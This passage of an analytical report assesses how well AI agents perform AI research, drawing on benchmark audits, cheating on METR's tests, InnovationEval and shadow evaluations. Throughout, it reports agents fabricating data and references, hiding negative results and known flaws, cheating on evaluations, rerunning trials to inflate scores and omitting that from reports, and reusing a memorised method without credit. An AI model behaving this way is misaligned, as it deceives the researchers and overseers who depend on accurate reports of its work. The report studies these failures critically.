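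Agents can easily repeat runs, so most of the cost is chips and model use. Lambert notes that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. A laboratory can rarely afford to repeat the training of its largest models, so it has to estimate the noise from smaller models.

### How agents report their own work

All of this assumes that the scores came from real experiments, which was often false in 2025. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended research topics from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from made-up or placeholder data.

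The execution logs show that this happened because the agent often made up plausible numbers when a program crashed or software was missing, then carried on as though the experiment had worked. It did this even when its instructions explicitly told it not to invent results. Ten tasks are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. The papers were also dangerous because they read well. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rest of each paper too, the papers scored 7.75 out of 10 for clarity but only 4.05 for soundness.

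Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale with models from early 2026. Each of three agents made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, which produced 117 papers for about $1,000. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and revised their drafts. Zhang and colleagues then compared every paper with the code, logs and data that the agent had left behind.

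| Problem | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Kimi Code with K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings in the paper contradict the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| References are invented or wrong | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments are too small to support a conclusion | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| The agent left out parts of its own plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex rarely invented anything, but it often ran one small study and called it a pilot. Kimi planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them and sometimes reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code was the most ambitious in other respects, but tended to invent results when an experiment failed. When Codex used faster GPUs to repeat the topics that required GPUs, its review scores fell slightly.

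Reviewers who saw only the papers missed much of this. Zhang and colleagues first used an automatic reviewer that reads the manuscript and scores it on the scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for rejected and accepted human papers at ICLR in 2025 (5.34 and 5.59). The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the files, and the average fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex, and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi. The two kinds of review used different reviewers and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. But Zhang and colleagues checked the contradictions themselves and judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

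### What newer models have changed

The strongest models now rarely invent results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent program and model on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in three of their 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36. The tasks and definitions differ from those in MLR-Bench, but the drop from eight in ten to three in a hundred probably reflects real progress.

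Claims that the experiments didn't support were about equally common in all eight combinations. In 72% of the 800 runs, the code differed from the method in the report. In 78%, the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative ones. The most common problem, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work but reported the same conclusion anyway. In one run, an agent forecasting the load on a heating and cooling system noticed that its baseline was broken. It could have fixed this by changing one line, but it left the baseline broken and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim.

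These percentages come from another AI agent that Fei and colleagues used to examine the runs. They compared its findings with those of human experts on 50 runs and found good agreement overall, but they have less confidence in the category that includes the 82.5% figure. The study covers only agents, so we can't tell how many published human papers would fail the same checks.

Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in much longer projects. They told their two agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

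This problem is in some ways easier to solve than fabrication. If the agent has already written down that a baseline is broken, the surrounding program can reject the report until the agent repairs the baseline or withdraws the claim. Fei and colleagues suggest a rule like this but didn't test it. An agent might satisfy the rule by describing the flaw more mildly.

### Experts' tests fail too

People also build tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. To make SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had repeatedly failed. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

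In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if it used another name. In another 19%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one human programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

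The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a score above about 84% would suggest that the model had guessed the missing details or memorized them. OpenAI found evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced an option that the description didn't name. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

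OpenAI recommended that laboratories switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. Models may pass others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories. Errors in the benchmark therefore both raise and lower scores,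 and these effects don't necessarily cancel out.

METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. R&D World lists what happened under other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
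|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the interval in the middle row is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts discards data from some of the most informative tasks, and METR had few long tasks to begin with.

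Each rule depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the tasks where Sol cheated were no harder for it than others of the same length. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule, counting cheating as failure, makes sense for someone deciding what work they can safely hand over, since a cheated task is still undone. But the choice of rule depends on the purpose of the test, so more runs wouldn't have settled it. Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, may be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

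### Using models as judges

Experts who check research are scarce and slow, so many laboratories and researchers use language models to check it instead. Chen and colleagues tested their own automatic judge against ten experienced conference reviewers, two for each paper. On all five criteria, the judge's scores did not differ from a human's significantly more than two humans' scores differed from each other.

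Agreement between human reviewers is a low standard. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be a poor judge of whether a result is true. A small study may also fail to detect a real difference.

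Conference decisions are an awkward standard for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found that human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than rejected ones, while the automatic reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Part of that gap exists because the conference used the human scores to decide which papers to accept, so a second group of human reviewers would probably also have shown a smaller difference. But the automatic reviewer did seem weak. Zhang and colleagues judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected.

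Suppose a laboratory used a judge with these rates to screen 100 results from its agents, ten of which were sound. The judge would pass about eight sound results and 47 unsound ones, so only 14% of the results it passed would be sound, up from 10% before screening. A judge that passed 90% of sound results and 5% of unsound ones would raise that share to 67%. When most results are unsound, a judge's most important quality is how rarely it passes them.

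Judges do better when they can inspect the files. Fei and colleagues compared their agent, which could read and run everything, with Claude Opus 5 reading only a transcript. The agent found 81% of the failures that human experts had identified, and Opus 5 found 64%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is also somewhat encouraging. Agents investigated each suspicious task and a researcher made the final decision. Together they classed 200 tasks as broken, compared with 249 for groups of five engineers. The largest disagreement was over tests that checked too little. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. To find this fault, a reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would still pass.

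A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model that did the work. In MLR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored experiments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had run, and Claude gave much higher scores. But the comparison doesn't include experiments by Gemini, so Claude may be a more generous judge in general. Zhang and colleagues found that all their automatic reviewers, whatever the model, gave credit for honesty about negative results, and they believe human reviewers wouldn't count this as a strength. An agent can exploit this by running a small experiment that fails and describing the failure candidly.

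The problem gets worse if agents revise their work until the judge approves it. If an agent writes ten versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will tend to choose one the judge has overrated, for the same reason that the best of ten identical runs looks like an improvement. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes.

Even a judge with full access can be misled by code that looks right. One of Fei and colleagues' tasks was to find the arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code that produced the fewest errors. The agent's program contained a genuine search, but by default it skipped the search and wrote out a stored answer, probably from an earlier search. The agent described this default openly in the code. A judge who saw the search code and a plausible answer might still have approved both. To notice that the score didn't come from the search,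 the judge would have had to trace which part of the program ran.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Checking a piece of work doesn't always take less effort than doing it. A bug repair with good tests can take hours to write and minutes to check, but only because someone has already written the tests, and the SWE-bench audits show how much effort that can take. The effort is worthwhile because a good specification can be used to judge thousands of attempts. A research question usually needs an answer only once, so the effort of specifying it goes toward a single result.

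Without such a specification, checking the work can cost far more than doing it. Zhang and colleagues' agents produced a paper for about $9. If an expert took four hours to check one at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its speed-up experiment, each check would cost $600. Kirgis and colleagues found expert grading so demanding that they could study only two papers. Lee (2026) also points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether finished work is any good.

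Some parts of research do have a clear specification. A program can check whether each number in a paper matches the results file, whether every cited paper exists and whether the baseline ran. These checks would catch most of the faults that Zhang and colleagues counted as fabrication, and a laboratory could run them cheaply on every report. It's much harder to check whether an experiment tests its stated hypothesis, because the judge has to understand the question as well as the author does.

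A judge can also check a conclusion only against what the agent recorded. If the bug-repair model improved because its new training examples were longer, and the agent never considered length as an explanation, the code, logs and report will still be consistent. To detect the effect of length, someone would have to think of training a second model on long examples unrelated to bugs.

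## Choosing problems and finding new methods

A researcher needs research judgement to think of that second model. This is the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve effort, and researchers often call it taste. A LessWrong post, *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM*, points out that many benchmarks measure the engineering skills of AI systems but few measure their research judgement. Judgement is hard to test because the work often has no agreed score and no known route to a result.

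### What research judgement consists of

Part of machine-learning research is choosing which question to study. The bug-repair team could study why its model loses track of functions in other files, or why the model misreads so many bug reports. The team should pick the question whose answer would improve the model most for the effort. But nobody knows how hard either question is until the work is well under way, so a researcher has to guess from experience with similar problems.

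Judgement also includes predicting which experiment will be informative. An experiment can distinguish two explanations only if each would lead to a different result. The team would learn nothing about the effect of length from another batch of long bug repairs, since the model should improve under either explanation.

Finally, a researcher has to know when to stop. Suppose the team gives a new method a 30% chance of working. It runs a small trial that would show a gain 40% of the time if the method works, and 5% of the time, by luck, if it doesn't. The trial shows no gain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method works is now

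$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.21.$$

The team should therefore hardly change its mind. Three independent failures of this kind would lower the chance that the method works to about 10%, and a single failure in a larger trial that detects 95% of working methods would lower it to 2%. The arithmetic is easy. Most of the skill is in estimating numbers that researchers aren't given, such as the 30% starting chance and the 40% of working methods that the small trial detects.

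### Rediscovering a published method

Agents did poorly in early tests of whether they could invent methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* describes a 2025 benchmark of seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the best human entry. *ResearchGym* (2026) took five tasks from recent papers and gave agents everything except the new method each paper had introduced. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs.

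In October 2026, Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave newer models far more computing power. It tests whether an agent can find a new training method as good as one that people had recently published and the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that the attempt failed. With SDPO, the model also sees feedback such as the error message and reconsiders each part of its attempt. Training then moves the model towards the choices it would have made with that information.

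Two agents took the test, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Their score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that they matched. In a hypothetical example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO 60, a new method that scored 55 would match half of the improvement.

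On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or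 already existed. Anyone who delegates a project to such an agent would have to check every claim, which removes some of the benefit of delegating.

SDPO is a demanding comparison, though, because it worked well enough to be published. Many other human teams presumably used similar amounts of computing on ideas that failed and never became papers. The agents couldn't produce a publishable innovation on demand in this test, but a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either, so the agents weren't necessarily worse. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic has available internally, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited this model's abilities in frontier AI research.

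### Models that already knew the answer

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised details of it. This made them unsuitable for testing whether a model could invent the method, but Owen and Bye used them to find out whether a model that knew the method could make it work.

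Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't credit the SDPO paper, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments showed no benefit. It then presented another change, which added little to its score, as its main contribution. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result.

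Knowing the method was not enough for the agents, so execution is a problem as well as ideas. Agents write code well, but a paper never specifies everything. For example, someone has to decide how much weight to give the new training signal relative to the old one, and a bad value can hide the whole benefit. In the earlier test based on GPT-2 speed records, agents also recovered less than half of the human speed-up even when they had a description of each improvement.

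Execution in this sense also requires judgement. When Fable 5.1's experiments failed, either SDPO didn't suit the task or the implementation had a fault. Because people had already made the method work, a fault was much more likely, and a good researcher would have kept looking for it. A model that had come up with SDPO by itself would have had no published result to justify persisting after the same failures.

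Ideas still matter. The models that had no knowledge of SDPO found nothing comparable, and Astra probably did best because it recalled part of the answer. Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, so we can't tell from its score exactly how much that recall helped. The score of a skilled engineer given the same paper and the same 3,000 GPU-hours would be a useful comparison, because people often fail to reproduce published results on the first attempt.

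### Two questions without a fixed score

InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. These graders know the question well after months of work on it, and the agent can't look up their answer.

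The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance of graphics chips. One had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The other had to build a detector that warns when data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. A hospital might need such a detector if a new scanner made its existing model's predictions unreliable.

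The first paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the second scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents rejected these hypotheses after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agents began with the most ambitious idea and discarded one idea after another, so they ended up with the least interesting one.

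The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It saw some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals is little evidence that all the others would fail. It is the same mistake as abandoning a method with a 21% chance of working because one weak trial failed.

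Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Seven hours before the deadline, one announced that it had finished, although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing, and a person can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The agents also forgot instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them without review.

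The agents did produce a few findings that interested the reviewers. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personality agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. The agents were also mostly honest. Subagents (copies of the model that the main agent assigned to parts of the project) misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues saw no attempt to make the findings look better than they were. The agents in InnovationEval behaved worse, possibly because they had a score they could inflate.

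Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, with a median of 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop, but the agents got past every obstacle except one fault in OpenClaw itself. Even these specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability, though the agents' weak judgement was closer to what they expected.

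### Would a better agent program have helped?

One objection to these results is that the program around the model was too weak. An expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a report from Nature, thought the system lacked guardrails and that a stricter system could solve some of the problems. A stricter program could surely enforce the page limit, and it could also stop an agent from starting to write during the first two days. Kirgis and colleagues had a rule against starting that early, but they let a subagent waive it if the exploration seemed sufficient.

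It is less clear whether a program can make an agent explore well. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and restarted the agent whenever it stopped too early. This agent's use of real data in which the shift had happened naturally was a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing.

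Claude Fable 5 was asked to improve the OpenClaw set-up after studying the logs of two trial runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. Letting Opus 4.8 reason more helped more. In the trial runs, its reasoning was switched off, and it skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail on others. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leading members disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The two papers also represent only one kind of research, and nobody knows how much progress at a leading laboratory depends on it. Still, the faults were serious enough that other reviewers would probably have rejected the papers too.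 A similar set-up had previously built and released an iPhone app without help, so the length of the projects alone doesn't explain the agents' trouble.

### An open problem that agents solved better than people

Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors had a very different result. It tested whether a strong model can learn well from a teacher that makes mistakes, which matters for AI safety because people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. A weaker model stood in for the human teacher. Agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23%. If the weaker model got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80% (invented figures), the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and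 shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which was much of the judgement in this case. An agent could then try an idea and check its score, without having to decide whether the idea was interesting or whether a reader would find the evidence convincing. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, while the two people had about a week, or perhaps 80 working hours between them. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of attempts, though the agents' time was still cheap at $18,000.

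Having a score can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in InnovationEval had one too. They were compared with a strong existing method and a published success, whereas the agents at Anthropic were compared with a week's work by two people, who had left most of the gap open. Trials in InnovationEval may also have needed more compute. If a proper test of a post-training method takes 100 GPU-hours (again an invented figure), 3,000 GPU-hours allow only 30 tests, and an agent has to choose them well. The two results are compatible if agents need less judgement when trials take little compute and a lot of improvement is still available.

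### Choosing the next step

Other tests try to measure judgement directly. Anthropic took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the solution. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

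With 129 moments, chance typically moves such a figure by about four points, so the improvement is probably real. But Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude chooses better than researchers do.

Testing a model only at moments when the researcher was wrong can make it look better than the researcher when it is worse. Suppose there are two possible steps at every moment, and the researcher picks the better one 80% of the time and the model 60% of the time, independently of each other. The model is right in 60% of the cases where the researcher was wrong, but over all moments the researcher is right in 73% of the cases where the two disagree. A researcher who always followed the model's advice would pick the better step 60% of the time instead of 80%.

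The judge could also see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's proposal, which might have led to a detour too. The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people, because the same judge assessed every model on the same moments.

TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, avoids the selection of human errors. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model must predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. At first, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Agreement improved after the experts discussed their scores and the team kept only the preferences they felt confident about. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the final answers 77% of the time.

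Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, scoring 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. On 92 pairs, 60% is only slightly better than we might expect from guessing. The benchmark also scores models on whether they agree with experts who judged the proposals before anyone had run the experiments. Sometimes a proposal that most experts dislike turns out to be the important one, and a model that picked it would lose a point.

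### A lasting limit or a skill like others

These results have left people divided over whether judgement will remain a human task. Those who think it will can point to how slowly people acquire it. A researcher may need years to find out whether a choice of topic was good, and each choice happens only once. Models, by contrast, improve fastest where a program can check thousands of answers a day. If experts barely agree about proposals, it is also hard to say what a laboratory should train a model to choose. People still supply the main ideas at the leading companies. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

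Models may also be bad at learning from their own failures during a project, which would make it hard for them to choose the next experiment. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. The models didn't improve even after 30 attempts.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* argues that commercial pressure will keep AI from developing taste, because taste in any field consists mainly of rejecting things and AI companies need products that get along with everybody. When Fable 5.2 read the essay, it raised five objections and then withdrew all of them after some argument. Researchers do have to reject most ideas, and a model that gives up a sound objection under pressure is a poor judge of them. Companies might not sell a stubborn model to the public, but a laboratory could still train one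 for its own research.

If agents began to pass shadow evaluations regularly, it would be hard to keep believing in a lasting limit. One acceptance could be luck, but if the original researchers accepted agents' work on eight or nine of a dozen unpublished questions, judgement would no longer be something only people can supply.

Anthropic expects something like this to happen. It suggests that models might fail at research taste for a while and then become good at it, as they did with explaining jokes and reasoning about what other people believe. The best support for this comes from the next-step results, along with the benefits of more reasoning on TASTE and in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. A laboratory could also train a model to predict the results of the thousands of past experiments it has on record. That would give the model practice at one part of judgement, with a clear answer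 to check each prediction against.

What a model learns this way might not carry over to other parts, since predicting which learning rate will win is very different from deciding that a whole line of research has become pointless. In the discussion of *Taste: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* on LessWrong, one commenter who worked on the benchmark distinguishes judging work that is easy to check from judging work that is hard to check. The commenter is unsure whether training on one hard-to-check benchmark would help with others, and suspects that models would already be much stronger if it did.

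Evidence from the newest models is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from 17 November 2026 in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tried real tasks from the institute's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. If models keep improving at checkable tasks for another year or two while researchers still give the models' open-ended papers one or two points out of six, that would be strong evidence against the idea that judgement improves along with other abilities.

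### Replacing judgement with many cheap trials

A laboratory may also be able to manage without good judgement if it can try enough ideas. If each trial independently has a chance $p$ of finding a useful method, then the chance that at least one of $n$ trials succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each trial has a 1% chance of success, a laboratory needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher whose judgement raises the chance per trial to 5% needs only about 60. Avoiding those 240 trials saves about 120,000 GPU-hours if each trial takes 500, but only about 20 hours on one chip if each takes five minutes. Karpathy's agent made 700 attempts in two days, so only a small share of them needed to succeed.

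Anthropic thinks much of AI research can work like this. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, people mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company says Claude excels at such work. On this view, progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets results. The weak-supervision project is the best example supporting this view, since 800 hours of cheap attempts produced better results than two trained researchers did.

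SDPO is a problem for this argument. It is one of many improvements to post-training rather than a rare breakthrough like the Transformer, so by this argument it should have needed little inspiration. Yet agents with 3,000 GPU-hours achieved at most 15% of its benefit.

The formula also assumes that each trial has an independent chance of success. If agents keep proposing variations of the same few ideas, the hundredth trial adds very little. If those ideas work for only half of all problems, for example, even an unlimited number of trials would leave the other half unsolved.

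According to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in a twelve-week experiment on the research platform alphaXiv. People chose the general directions and set the budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments. The agents criticised each other's plans, reran calculations and publicly withdrew false claims, but they often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

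Two AI judges compared 202 of these papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which:

| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' large lead in rigour is doubtful because AI judges may give too much credit for careful presentation. The agents scored slightly lower on novelty and significance, which is consistent with the choice of topics. People also had to go through the papers afterwards to find the results that deserved attention, so producing more papers did not remove the need for judgement.

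AI reviewers might take over some of that sorting. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To test whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, someone would have to show them good and bad papers on the same question.

If many easy trials could replace judgement, we would expect discoveries to speed up first where trials are easiest to run and check. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026, which partly fit this expectation. The discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply, and that of mathematical results somewhat. There was no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, meaning faster or more efficient solutions, although this kind of search should be good at finding them. METR calls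 these observations very loose and points out that AI companies may not publish what they find, which is especially plausible for a method that makes training cheaper.

A more direct test would be to repeat InnovationEval with 30,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,000, using a paper that the models haven't seen. If Sol then achieved most of the human improvement, a shortage of trials would have been the main obstacle. If it still achieved about 15%, more computing power alone wouldn't make up for not knowing what to try.

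## What the laboratories' own records show

In most tests, an agent gets one task and works on it alone. In a laboratory, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, correct the agent along the way and throw out what doesn't work. An unreliable agent may therefore speed up research, while an agent with excellent test scores may change little if other kinds of work limit the laboratory's progress. AI companies publish a good deal about how much their staff use agents, less about how often the agents succeed, and very little about how much faster their models improve as a result.

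### Code and agent hours

Anthropic's best-known figures measure the amount of code. They put Claude's share at over 80% and show an eightfold rise in what a typical engineer merges. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. But an agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. A simple model shows how such an argument works. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ all the researcher's other work and $Y$ the total output, and suppose that code has a weight of one third (an invented figure):

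$$Y = C^{1/3} H^{2/3}.$$

If $C$ rises eightfold and $H$ stays the same, $Y$ doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If only half of the new code is useful, $C$ rises only fourfold and $Y$ rises by a factor of about 1.6.

The assumption about quality is the weak point, because people will ask for nearly worthless code when producing another thousand lines takes almost no effort. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

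By OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, agent time was still below human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

Fortune (2026) describes a few people who are comfortable running many agents and a majority who use them more sparingly and hesitantly. An average can hide this difference. If nine out of ten researchers use one agent-day each and the other uses 22, the average is also 3.1.

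An hour of agent time isn't a fixed amount of work either. An agent that spends all night retrying a broken fix adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night finding the cause of the fault. OpenAI warns that research probably won't speed up as much as these measures rise. The companies also produced the figures themselves. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

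### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

Success rates are more informative than hours. OpenAI calculates them by having an AI agent review its researchers' sessions and decide whether each task succeeded. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may make the rates too high for research as a whole, since such work is probably harder for agents.

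In the company's September report, success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's figures for August to October, which TechRadar reported, put success at 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work made a larger difference than the length:

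| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing the software that serves finished models | 25% |

Clear feedback explains part of this ranking. An agent monitoring a run has a steady stream of measurements, while one building a training environment has to work out what a good solution looks like. The last row is harder to explain, because a program can time the serving software and compare its output with the old version's. Perhaps the reason is that this software is large, old and full of undocumented decisions, like the mature projects in METR's trial with experienced developers.

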